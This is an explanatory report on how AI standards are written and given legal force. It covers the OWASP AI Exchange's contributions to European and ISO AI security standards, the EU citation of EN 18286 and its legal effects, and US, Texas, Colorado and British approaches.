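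Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for a job that requires a certificate, which 50 of the younger applicants and 30 of the older ones have. One program invites everyone with the certificate and no one else, so it invites older applicants only 60% as often as younger ones. A second program invites 40 people from each group. This makes the invitation rates equal, but at least ten qualified younger people miss out and at least ten older people without the certificate get an interview.

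A bias standard that compares invitation rates would favour the second program, while one that compares how often qualified people are rejected would favour the first. The two measures express different ideas of equal treatment, so no experiment can show which is right, and whoever picks one is deciding a question of equality policy.

Under the Commission's quality checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. These requirements can conflict, because a committee can't write a reproducible test for bias without deciding what counts as bias.

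Critics also make a constitutional argument. In *Meroni*, a 1958 case about subsidies for scrap metal, the Court of Justice held that a European institution may not give wide discretionary powers to private bodies. Critics argue that harmonised standards on fundamental rights do this. The Commission can reply that it keeps the final decision because it reviews each text before citation, and that Parliament and member states can object afterwards. It can also say that standards are voluntary, but as Anjinho noted in the opening letter, following the standard can in practice be the only way to show compliance.

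The best reply to BEUC is that if standards bodies stay out of such questions and lawmakers do not answer them, the companies that sell the software will. They would choose the measure in private, with less scrutiny than JTC 21 gets and a strong interest in the result. Almost any pass mark for accuracy or safety involves a judgement about acceptable harm, so lawmakers cannot settle every threshold themselves, and a complete ban on value choices would leave standards bodies very little to standardise.

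The case for a broad ban is weak, but there are strong reasons to move the largest choices to Parliament, or to the Commission under powers that Parliament gives it. Either could decide which kinds of unequal treatment hiring software must avoid and how much difference is tolerable. JTC 21 could then specify how many applications to test, how to group the applicants and how to report the uncertainty. The same division would suit OWASP, whose Testing Guide already includes tests for bias. Its volunteers may well design better tests than a formal committee, but they have no more right than JTC 21 to decide how much discrimination a job applicant should accept.

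## How volunteer work becomes a formal standard

Volunteers can offer their text to a formal committee, but they cannot give it official standing themselves. The clearest example in AI security is OWASP's AI Exchange, a free guide to threats against AI systems and ways to counter them. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* claims that the project contributed 50 pages to the security standard for the AI Act, now prEN 18282, and 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, the international guidance on AI security. It is much harder to find out how many of those pages the committees kept.

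Suppose an engineer in Lagos writes a paragraph for the Exchange on how to detect data poisoning, in which an attacker slips false examples into a model's training data. Nigeria has no vote in CEN or CENELEC, so the engineer has no national body that could take the paragraph to JTC 21. OWASP could take it there. But if JTC 21 used the paragraph, the engineer would have to pay to read the result and could not correct it directly.

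### From a company's framework to a public guide

Rob van der Veer started the project in October 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide", and it became the AI Exchange a year later. He is now Chief AI Officer at Software Improvement Group, a Dutch consultancy that donated the first framework of threats and controls, according to OWASP's *Connect with us*. Volunteers then expanded this work. OWASP lists 83 contributors from 25 countries, some of whom wrote whole sections while others fixed the wording. Anyone can propose a change on GitHub, but people who want to join the authors' group go through screening.

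OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* describes the aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". Under the charter's roadmap, the volunteers finish version 1.0 and then feed it into at least the AI Act and ISO/IEC 27090. To make this easy, they release the text under CC0, which waives their copyright, so anyone may copy, change or sell it without naming the source.

### A seat without a vote

Van der Veer first took the material to JTC 21 as an expert from the Netherlands. He joined working group 5 (WG 5), which writes the cybersecurity standard. He told OWASP's board in an email, *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* (van der Veer, 2024), that OWASP's involvement had until then "depended completely" on him. Some people in the European committees had also asked about OWASP's status, since it was not an official standards body.

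OWASP applied for a liaison in January 2024, and the European countries approved it in a six-week vote. The liaison costs about $700 a year for each working group and allows OWASP to read the group's documents, propose text and attend meetings, but not to vote. Van der Veer expected the committee to stop seeing the material as "something that Rob and his team have been preparing". He could also bring OWASP colleagues to meetings or send one in his place.

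The liaison seems to have let more people take part. OWASP lists 17 contributors who reviewed the European draft in the summer of 2026. Nine are in the United States and two in Nigeria, so most had no national body in CEN. One works for OpenAI, so this route is open to AI developers as well as independent volunteers.

OWASP also has a liaison with the group behind ISO/IEC 27090, which is working group 4 of SC 27, the ISO/IEC committee for information security. ISO lists OWASP in category C, for organisations that contribute technically to a working group and take an active part in it. This listing is the best confirmation from the formal side, but it shows only that OWASP had access, not that the group used its text.

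### What the committees took over

The boldest claim, also one of the earliest, comes from the February 2024 slides *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (van der Veer, 2024), which report that JTC 21 "adopted verbatim" content from the Exchange for the AI Act. But work on prEN 18282 did not formally begin until 2 October 2024, according to DIN's *prEN 18282*. If the committee had copied the text by February, it must have put it in a preparatory document.

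A year later, in *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025), van der Veer told the board that the Exchange's framework was in both documents. WG 5 had approved the European draft, which went to the Commission and EU countries for consultation on 7 February 2025. He proposed a press release for March, on the theme that OWASP's practitioners keep standards practical and out of the "ivory tower".

This was probably the same review in which Commission officials found problems across the AI Act drafts. JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben (2025), summed up the result as a "shared understanding of remaining gaps". The drafters began their complete rewrite of the cybersecurity text later that year, so the draft WG 5 approved in February 2025 differs from the one the public saw in 2026. Some or all of OWASP's 50 pages may have disappeared in between.

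The 2026 draft of *prEN 18282* (iTeh Standards) follows the AI Act more closely than it follows the Exchange. Its chapter on countermeasures covers the same five categories as Article 15(5) of the Act: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion (inputs designed to mislead a model), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each, it sets out how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem, using the same five verbs as the Article. The Exchange instead sorts threats by whether they arise during development, through use of the model, or through other attacks on a running system.

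Some details in the draft do resemble the Exchange. One heading uses the phrase "impact limitation", which is also the Exchange's name for a group of controls. Both texts also treat model theft and the theft of users' input as separate threats. But most of this vocabulary is common in AI security, so it is weak evidence of copying. The draft's foreword names WG 5 but not OWASP, which does not rule out copying because CC0 text can be reused without credit.

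The definitions of data poisoning and model theft in the European draft come from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090. If OWASP's volunteers shaped those definitions, their work reached the European standard indirectly.

A statement from Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, the convenor of WG 5, would help, but it would not be fully independent because OWASP lists her as a contributor for mapping the Exchange to other standards. In StandICT.eu's *Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug*, a description of her EU-funded work, she mentions close collaboration with several ISO/IEC and European committees but not with OWASP. The omission may mean little, since the text is short and about a grant.

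It seems very likely that OWASP supplied a lot of material and that the committees discussed it. It is unclear whether much of OWASP's wording survived. Someone could find out by comparing the published drafts with dated versions of the Exchange, whose editing history is public on GitHub, but nobody appears to have done so.

### Where the two documents stand

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent guide, dates the start of the work to 2022. The standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each describing the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. The guide's main criticism is that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks and largely leaves out accidents, bugs and insiders. The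 standard is guidance, so companies can choose how much of it to use.

The European standard will be stricter. A provider of a high-risk system would have to identify the system's vulnerabilities and threats, choose measures, test them and document the results. Separate clauses cover testing against poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks, and another covers acceptance criteria. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

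CEN and CENELEC sent prEN 18282 to national bodies on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the original due date. After the enquiry, WG 5 began resolving comments and revising the text, according to StandICT.eu's *Mirna Novak*, a profile of one of its experts. This suggests that JTC 21 is not using the October 2025 shortcut, so an eight-week formal vote will probably follow. The catalogue's forecast of publication on 12 January 2027 therefore looks optimistic.

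### One person in several seats

Van der Veer leads the Exchange, represents OWASP at CEN and CENELEC, and co-edits the standard the Exchange is meant to influence. OWASP says EU member states elected him co-editor. He also works for a consultancy that advises companies on AI security and may gain business from his reputation. None of this shows that he favoured OWASP's text improperly. An editor who knows both documents well can spot where they conflict, and WG 5 can overrule him. But when OWASP reports that a committee welcomed its work, the report often comes from someone who has a role in both OWASP and the committee.

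The arrangement is also fragile. When OWASP's treasurer asked in 2024 how the organisation should manage its new liaison, the board decided to set up a project to coordinate such links. Van der Veer asked not to join it, but he recruited two candidates to help. He was already working on both standards and coordinating about 50 experts for the Exchange, and he wanted other OWASP projects to deal with the committees' chairs directly.

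OWASP has since spread some of the work. Matt Houseman, an application security specialist, now represents it at SC 27's working group and chairs an OWASP group on ISO standards. OWASP's *Shaping International Security Standards* (2026) describes a session Houseman held in June to recruit more people. On the European side, van der Veer is still liaison and co-editor.

Practical support has been thin at times. In March 2026, van der Veer warned the board in *Need signing contact* (2026) that the Exchange might lose the venue for a policy forum in Washington because nobody had signed the contract. The forum went ahead in April and led to MOSAIC, an initiative to coordinate the many groups that write AI security guidance. MOSAIC's founding participants include NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, according to SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (2026),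 van der Veer asked the board to quickly approve an online home for MOSAIC, before another organisation set one up. He got a lot done this way, but OWASP would struggle to replace him.

### Free text in a document for sale

CEN and CENELEC reserve all rights of exploitation in prEN 18282 for their members, according to the draft's cover. The German edition of the draft starts at €149.80, according to DIN (2026), and the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 at €233.60, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026). Standards bodies get part of their income from such sales, so they cannot easily accept text that everyone must remain free to copy.

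Most OWASP documents, including the LLM Top 10, carry a "share-alike" licence, which requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to offer it on the same terms. An earlier OWASP project to improve ISO's standards used one too, according to its archived page (OWASP). If JTC 21 adapted a page of the Top 10, buyers of the standard could claim the right to republish that adaptation for free. The committee could ask the copyright holders for separate permission, but a text with hundreds of contributors may have hundreds of them. Because copyright protects only wording, a committee can always describe the same attack in its own words.

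CC0 solves the problem for the committee. The Lagos engineer's paragraph can go straight into the standard, and the original stays free on OWASP's website. But if WG 5 improves the paragraph, the Exchange can't copy the new wording back without permission, so the two versions will diverge. The volunteers also lose their claim to credit, which is one reason it is so hard to trace what happened to their work. CC0 doesn't cover patents, so the draft standard asks readers to report any relevant patents they know of.

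### Voting on a finished text

An organisation can avoid much of this rewriting by sending ISO and IEC a finished document. Their joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, has a procedure for "publicly available specifications". JTC 1 first decides whether to accept the organisation as a submitter, based on criteria such as how openly it works and how it handles patents. The organisation can then submit a specification directly to the enquiry stage, skipping the working drafts and committee drafts. National bodies apply the same two voting tests to it as to any other draft.

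OpenChain, a Linux Foundation project on managing open-source software, used this procedure for ISO/IEC 18974, which covers how a company deals with known security flaws in open-source components. The project still offers an equivalent text for free. In September 2025, OpenChain Project (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC had cited the standard in a webinar on the Cyber Resilience Act. A webinar mention is much less significant than inclusion in a harmonised standard, but the ISO/IEC number probably made the mention more likely.

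The procedure would suit the AI Exchange less well. National bodies need a fixed text to vote on, and volunteers change the Exchange continuously.

W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines are an example of a successful submission. They describe how developers can make websites usable for disabled people, and many of the requirements are easy to test. For example, normal-sized text must usually have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 against its background. W3C published version 2.0 in December 2008, and it became ISO/IEC 40500 in October 2012 with the same content. Governments that preferred to cite an ISO standard could then do so, and W3C continued to publish its own version for free.

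In 2014, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI included the same requirements in EN 301 549, a European accessibility standard. This gave the guidelines a route into EU law. EN 301 549 is also free to download.

Keeping the versions aligned proved harder. W3C released version 2.1 in June 2018, with new requirements for mobile devices and for people with low vision or cognitive disabilities. The European bodies adopted them that August. ISO and IEC kept the 2008 text, the first version of the 2.x guidelines, for thirteen years. In October 2025 they moved to version 2.2, which W3C had published two years earlier.

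### CycloneDX goes to an industry association

OWASP chose a faster route for CycloneDX, its format for listing the components of a piece of software. It took the format to Ecma International, an industry association in Geneva best known for the standard behind JavaScript. Ecma published version 1.6 as ECMA-424 in June 2024, about two months after OWASP released it.

The original authors gave up little control. Steve Springett, who leads CycloneDX and sits on OWASP's board, also chairs the Ecma committee responsible for it. The text is still free, since Ecma publishes its standards for free. But companies hold the votes at Ecma, and EU law does not include Ecma among its recognised standards bodies. Ecma can submit its standards to a fast-track ballot at JTC 1, as it did with Microsoft's office formats, and the national bodies would then have to approve the text.

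A data format suits this route because developers can show that it works by exchanging files. Showing that a list of threats works would be harder, and outsiders might reasonably object if only AI companies voted on which attacks to include.

### NIST starts the draft

NIST's zero drafts start with a public agency instead of a volunteer community, but they address the same problem. NIST launched the pilot in 2025 because few people can spare the time to sit on a standards committee. The agency asks the public for ideas, writes an early text and offers it to a standards body, which develops it under its own rules. The topics include how to test AI systems and how to document models and datasets.

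The Lagos engineer could comment on a zero draft without joining any organization. Copyright is also less of an obstacle, since US law does not protect works by federal employees. But NIST cannot make anyone adopt the draft. If the American national body proposed it to SC 42, experts from other countries could rewrite any of it. Even if NIST accepted the engineer's comment, a closed working group could remove the change a year later.

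### What each route gains and gives up

| Route | Recognition | Is the formal text free? | Who controls the next version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Exchange, through liaisons | International guidance and, if CEN and CENELEC approve it, a European standard | No | The formal committees |
| OpenChain, as a finished specification | International standard | OpenChain offers an equivalent | OpenChain writes it; national bodies must approve it |
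| Accessibility guidelines | International and European standards | Yes, from W3C and ETSI | W3C, but the formal bodies decide when to adopt it |
| CycloneDX | Industry standard | Yes | An Ecma committee, under the project's own leader |
| NIST zero drafts | None until a standards body adopts one | The draft is; an ISO standard usually is not | The body that adopts it |

Formal adoption also brings translation. The AI Exchange is in English, whereas prEN 18282 has official versions in English, French and German, and national bodies can translate it into other languages. A small company in Poland may find a Polish translation more useful than an extra hundred pages in English.

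Slow revision is a bigger problem for the AI Exchange than for the other projects, because attacks on AI change faster than rules on text contrast. The 2026 draft of prEN 18282 has only about a page specifically on threats to generative AI models. It makes no outside document binding, so JTC 21 would have to revise the standard to require a defence against a new kind of attack. The volunteers can respond much sooner, and one has already used an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to illustrate the Exchange's advice on isolating AI agents. But companies can ignore that advice, and many that read only the standard will never see it.

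## How regulators give standards legal force

Laws rarely require companies to follow a standard and more often reward those that do, for example by making it harder for a regulator to accuse them of breaking the law. The EU has the most elaborate process of this kind, and EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to complete it. OWASP and the IETF cannot use that process directly, but their documents can still gain legal weight through public tenders, codes of practice and private contracts.

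### From request to citation

The procedure starts with a request from the Commission, and a committee of member states votes on it. CEN and CENELEC then have a month to reply. The request lists the articles of the law that each standard must support. For EN 18286, this is Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the European Commission then had to assess it. The Commission hires outside consultants to assess standards for many laws, but it told the Ombudsman that for the AI Act it uses staff from two units of its AI Office, with help from its research centre. Standards assessed by the consultants often failed because of problems that officials now try to catch while the experts are still drafting.

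The officials use the quality checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under one of its criteria, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. The checklist was evidently written for physical products such as crash helmets, where this criterion makes sense. The criterion cannot apply literally to EN 18286, because a quality management standard sets requirements for the company. The Commission still had good reason to cite EN 18286, since Article 17 imposes a duty on companies.

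When a standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference (the number, title and year) but not the text. Since the *James Elliott* ruling, it has published references alongside EU legislation instead of among its notices. A decision to publish references can be very short. A July decision on digital product passports (European Commission, 2026) has one article that publishes the references and another that brings the decision into force the same day. The Commission announced its decision on EN 18286 on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

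### What a company gains from EN 18286

The European Commission explains that the presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof to the authorities. An inspector visiting a hiring-software company that follows EN 18286 has to assume that its quality management system meets Article 17 unless there is evidence otherwise. A company that designed its own system has to show how it meets each part of the article.

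The presumption covers only quality management, because EN 18286 is one part of what CEN-CENELEC describes as a broader suite. The hiring-software company could follow EN 18286 fully and still have no presumption that its training data are suitable or its rankings accurate.

Without a standard, some companies also need an outside assessment. The AI Act lets the hiring-software company assess its own product whether or not standards exist. But a company that sells facial-recognition systems can do this only if it applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute for them. Otherwise, a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved to check products, must assess the system.

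The 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council set a similar condition for ordinary products. A toy maker, for instance, can normally avoid an outside check by applying harmonised standards on toy safety. If the toy contains high-risk AI, it must also apply standards covering all the Act's technical requirements, from data quality to cybersecurity. EN 18286 doesn't count towards this because it covers quality management, which is in a different section of the Act. The toy maker would need a notified body today, but the rules for such products do not apply until August 2028.

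The amendments let most small and medium-sized firms meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way. The Commission must write guidelines that specify which parts. A small hiring-software company might therefore not need everything in EN 18286. The melanoma company can build its new duties into the quality system that medical-device law already requires.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because it found "foundational differences" from the AI Act, both in the meaning of risk and in the purpose of the management system. The standard would have been a convenient choice, since companies could already get certificates for it while the experts in JTC 21 were still arguing over their own text.

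ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally the organisation's own. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of the 50,000 qualified people who apply through it each year, or 1,000 people. An employer that wants to fill vacancies cheaply may see little risk, because it still has 49,000 good candidates. Under the Act's definition, the harm to the 1,000 people rejected counts even if it costs the employer nothing.

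ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of how an AI system affects individuals and society, and a conscientious company could protect applicants well by using the standard. But the standard lets an organisation leave out controls it considers unnecessary if it gives reasons, whereas the duties in Article 17 are mandatory.

In a more specific comparison, BSI (2026) finds nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on three of Article 17's requirements: a strategy for legal compliance, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities. Data management appears only among the controls that a company can choose. For monitoring after sale, ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation's performance, not how a product behaves in use. BSI sells certification and would profit if companies bought certificates for both standards, but anyone with the texts can check these gaps.

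ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful for compliance. A customer may ask for it in a contract, and a company that already keeps the records it requires will have less work to do for EN 18286.

### Objections and new editions

If the European Parliament or a member state formally objects to a standard, the Commission can restrict its citation instead of withdrawing it. In 2015 it did so for a standard on earth-moving machines, because the clause on what the driver could see did not adequately protect people nearby. Manufacturers could still rely on the rest of the standard.

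Rejected job applicants could not start this procedure themselves. They would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object, and show that the standard is at fault, not just the company that applied it.

A new edition also needs a new citation before it has legal effect. If CEN and CENELEC revised EN 18286 in 2029, the 2026 edition would keep its legal effect until the Commission assessed the revision and replaced the reference, usually after a period in which companies may use either edition.

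### The Commission's fallback

If the standards bodies do not deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead. The European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out the conditions. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and at least one of these things must have happened:

- No European standards body accepted the request.
- The standards missed the deadline.
- The standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights.
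- The standards do not comply with the request.

The Commission must also neither have cited a standard covering the same requirements nor expect to cite one within a reasonable period. It must consult an advisory forum, and a committee of member states votes on the text.

Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission's guidance calls this presumption "unique to harmonised standards", which is true only in comparison with codes of practice. Common specifications are also harder to ignore than harmonised standards, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution meets the Act's requirements at least as well. But they are temporary, because the Commission must repeal them when it cites a standard on the same subject.

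The missing accuracy standard in the melanoma company's case meets the condition on deadlines. The meaning of a "reasonable period" is less clear, and under the Act's preamble the Commission is to take technical complexity into account before it acts on a delay (European Union (2024)). The Commission has said it may publish guidance to fill the gaps, which would be quicker but would give no presumption of conformity.

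Under the condition on fundamental rights, the Commission could refuse to cite the bias standard and write its own rules if it thought the standard tolerated too much discrimination. Article 41 does not cover the quality management requirements in Article 17, so the Commission could not have written its own rules as a fallback if JTC 21 had failed to agree on EN 18286.

Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A hiring-software company might therefore not need prEN 18282. It would still need to show that it had dealt with attacks specific to AI, so a general software security standard might not be enough.

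### Volunteer texts in public tenders

*Chapter IV ICT Technical Specifications* of Regulation 1025/2012 allows the Commission to "identify" outside specifications, which clears them for use in public tenders. The Commission can act on a member state's proposal or on its own initiative. Before identifying a specification, it must consult a platform of standards organisations, governments and other interested groups, as well as specialists in the field.

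The European Commission's *Identification of ICT specifications* says this flexibility helps the EU keep up with fast changes in digital technology. In 2014 the Commission used the procedure to identify several IETF protocols, including IPv6, the internet's newer addressing system. Buyers do not have to use an identified specification, but if they write one into a tender, the winning bidder must comply with it.

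To qualify, a specification needs market acceptance and must come from a non-profit organisation with an open, consensus-based process. OWASP's CycloneDX seems a good candidate, because it helps different companies' software exchange data and an industry association has already approved it. The LLM Top 10 is a poor candidate because it sets few requirements that a bidder could show it had met, and OWASP's project leaders can publish it without consensus.

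If OWASP changed an identified specification, the Commission could identify the new version or withdraw the old one. It would not have to do either, so a buyer could end up asking for a version the volunteers had abandoned.

### robots.txt in the EU's code of practice

The AI Act has a separate section for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested standards for these models by October 2026. Without that request, the Commission could not write common specifications for them.

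In place of standards, the EU has a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies, researchers and campaigners. The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In the copyright chapter, AI companies promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt as specified in the IETF's RFC 9309, so an IETF text became part of EU regulation without a vote by any national standards body.

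RFC 9309, published in 2022, describes the robots.txt conventions that crawlers had followed since the 1990s and states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives it more weight. The AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for respecting copyright holders who reserve their rights, and signatories to the code agree to read robots.txt as one way of doing this.

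A company can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not create a presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by other adequate means. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. The original Act let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, but the amended article omits that power. The Commission now assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result.

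The code's wording matters to the IETF's AI Preferences group because signatories promise to follow RFC 9309 and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable for AI companies and publishers. The group's draft on attaching preferences to web pages would update RFC 9309. If the IETF published it, signatories might have to obey a newspaper's refusal to let its pages be used for AI training. Some participants' fear that their voluntary vocabulary would become compulsory therefore had some basis.

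It is unclear who would decide whether a new version is workable, because the IETF does not normally certify this for regulators. The four companies' rival signal for refusing AI training could gain recognition under the code, which also covers other machine-readable methods if a recognised standards organisation has adopted them, or if they are widely used and generally agreed on after discussions at EU level. That agreement would have to include more than the four large companies.

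### The American preference for private standards

Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, US federal agencies must use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that instead writes its own standard must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. This is almost the reverse of the EU system, where the European Commission requests the standard it needs from a short list of organisations.

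OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, sets five criteria for an eligible body: openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. ISO and IEC would generally qualify. The IETF has a strong case, although it does nothing to balance its participants' interests. OWASP's lack of technical appeals is a serious weakness. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is not a consensus standard, because a government agency decides what it contains. The circular also lets agencies use other documents that are already common in the market, and OMB singled out information technology as a field where they may need to.

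The preference applies only to agencies. A standard becomes binding on companies when an agency names it in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference, and it then has the same force as the regulation's own words. The agency must normally let the public comment on its proposal, and the Office of the Federal Register must approve the reference. The text must be reasonably available to the people it affects, but it need not be free. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit behind the EU case on access to standards, could post many such texts online for non-commercial use.

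Incorporation covers only the edition the agency names. In 2017 the US Access Board, a federal agency, incorporated version 2.0 of W3C's accessibility guidelines into its rules for federal technology. When W3C published version 2.1 the following year, the legal duty did not change. An agency regulating AI that incorporated the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM Top 10 would likewise have to write a new rule to require defences against the risks on the 2026 list.

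### State laws that name NIST and ISO

The United States has no general federal law comparable to the AI Act, so state legislatures have had to decide which AI documents to give legal weight. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, mainly prohibits harmful uses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It names NIST's Generative AI Profile, which adapts the Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.

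Under the statute, a Texas company has a defence if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including red teaming or an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company also substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile or another recognised risk framework. Compliance alone does not make the company immune. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify as a recognised framework, though the statute doesn't name it.

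Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first passed, gave standards a larger role. It required companies using high-risk AI to run a risk-management programme that took account of the latest NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A company that complied with one of these frameworks had a defence if it also found and fixed a violation. Lawmakers postponed the Act from February to June 2026 and then turned to replacing it with a narrower law. The original clauses show how legislators can write standards into law, but they are not a reliable guide to what Colorado companies must do now.

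A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could thus have had strong evidence in Colorado and no presumption in the EU. These results are compatible because Colorado's legislators wanted a sign that a company took risk seriously, which many frameworks can provide, while the Commission needed a text that matches Article 17 closely enough for inspectors to accept it as a substitute.

California gives standards less legal force. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. The law doesn't name any standards, so developers can largely choose which ones to discuss. But a developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its published framework. For now, this suits frontier models better than a compulsory standard would, because the formal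 bodies have published so little on dangerous capabilities.

### Britain: from a government code to ETSI

The British government published a voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity in January 2025, with 13 principles for developers and the organisations that use their systems. It always intended the code to become an international standard, and took it to ETSI, which published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European standard, EN 304 223, in early 2026.

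That is much faster than JTC 21. The British government brought a text it had already consulted on, and no company faced a fine for ignoring the result. Volunteers also had some influence. John Sotiropoulos, one of the leaders of OWASP's LLM project, wrote the guide to implementing the code.

EN 304 223 is a European standard but not a harmonised one for the AI Act, because the Commission's request went only to CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows it has useful evidence of good practice but no presumption of conformity.

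The text could become binding in the same way as parts of an earlier British code. In 2018 the government published a voluntary code on the security of connected consumer devices, such as baby monitors. ETSI turned it into a standard, EN 303 645. In April 2024 Britain made three of the code's main provisions compulsory, including a ban on universal default passwords. Manufacturers can comply by meeting the matching clauses of the ETSI standard. The voluntary period gave companies more than five years to prepare, but it also left consumers with insecure devices during that time.

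### OWASP in payment-card rules

Private companies gave OWASP's advice practical force long before any AI law existed. Visa, Mastercard and other large card networks set up a council that writes security rules for businesses that handle card payments. A shop agrees to these rules in its contract with the bank that processes its payments. If it breaks them, it may have to pay penalties or may lose the ability to take cards, which could be worse for an online shop than a regulator's fine.

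Early versions of the rules required businesses to develop web applications using secure coding guidelines "such as" OWASP's guide. A 2018 version listed common vulnerabilities and added that when sources such as OWASP's guide changed, businesses must use the current best practices. The current rules describe the main kinds of attack themselves, so a change to an OWASP list has less direct effect.

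OWASP's advice even reached state law this way. Since 2010, Nevada has required businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of the card rules, which are set by a private council. For some of those years, the rules referred to OWASP's volunteer-written advice, but the words "such as" left businesses free to follow a comparable guide.

These examples concern OWASP's older work on web applications. No card network appears to require its LLM Top 10. The online shop's assistant might still come under the card rules if it handles card numbers, and a bank or insurer could use its own contract to ask for tests against the LLM Top 10.

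### Fixed and moving references

Regulators have to choose between naming one edition of a document and accepting whatever its authors publish next:

| Route | How strongly it binds | Who checks the text first | If the source changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standard | Optional, with a presumption of conformity | National bodies, then the Commission | The old edition counts until the Commission replaces it |
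| EU common specifications | Same presumption; departures need justification | The Commission and member states | The Commission must amend its own text |
| EU procurement list | Only through a tender | The Commission, after consultation | The Commission may accept the new version or withdraw the old one |
| RFC 9309 in the EU code | Signatories' promise, without a presumption | The IETF, then the code's drafters and the Commission | Later versions count if the IETF shows they are workable |
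| US incorporation by reference | As strongly as the regulation itself | The agency, after public comment | The named edition still applies |
| Texas's reference to NIST | Helps with a defence | NIST; the legislature chose the document | The latest version applies |
| British code as an ETSI standard | Voluntary | The government, then ETSI | ETSI must revise its own version |
| Payment-card rules | By contract | The card networks' council | Depends on the rules' wording |

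A fixed reference protects companies from surprises and keeps the decision with someone the public can hold responsible. It suits EN 18286 much better than it suits a list of attacks, because the list goes out of date faster.

A moving reference keeps the law current, but it also gives power to whoever writes the document. Texas lawmakers do not control what NIST puts in the next version of its profile. If the federal government removed guidance on bias, a Texas company could follow the shorter version and keep its defence. If a law referred to an OWASP list in the same way, a few project leaders would have that power.

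The code's clause on robots.txt accepts later versions only on a condition, which is meant to avoid both problems. Regulators could do the same with OWASP's lists, for example by having a public authority review each new edition within three months and state which parts apply. The authority would need staff who understand the attacks. Even the Commission, which has specialists, took about three months to assess and cite a single standard on quality management.
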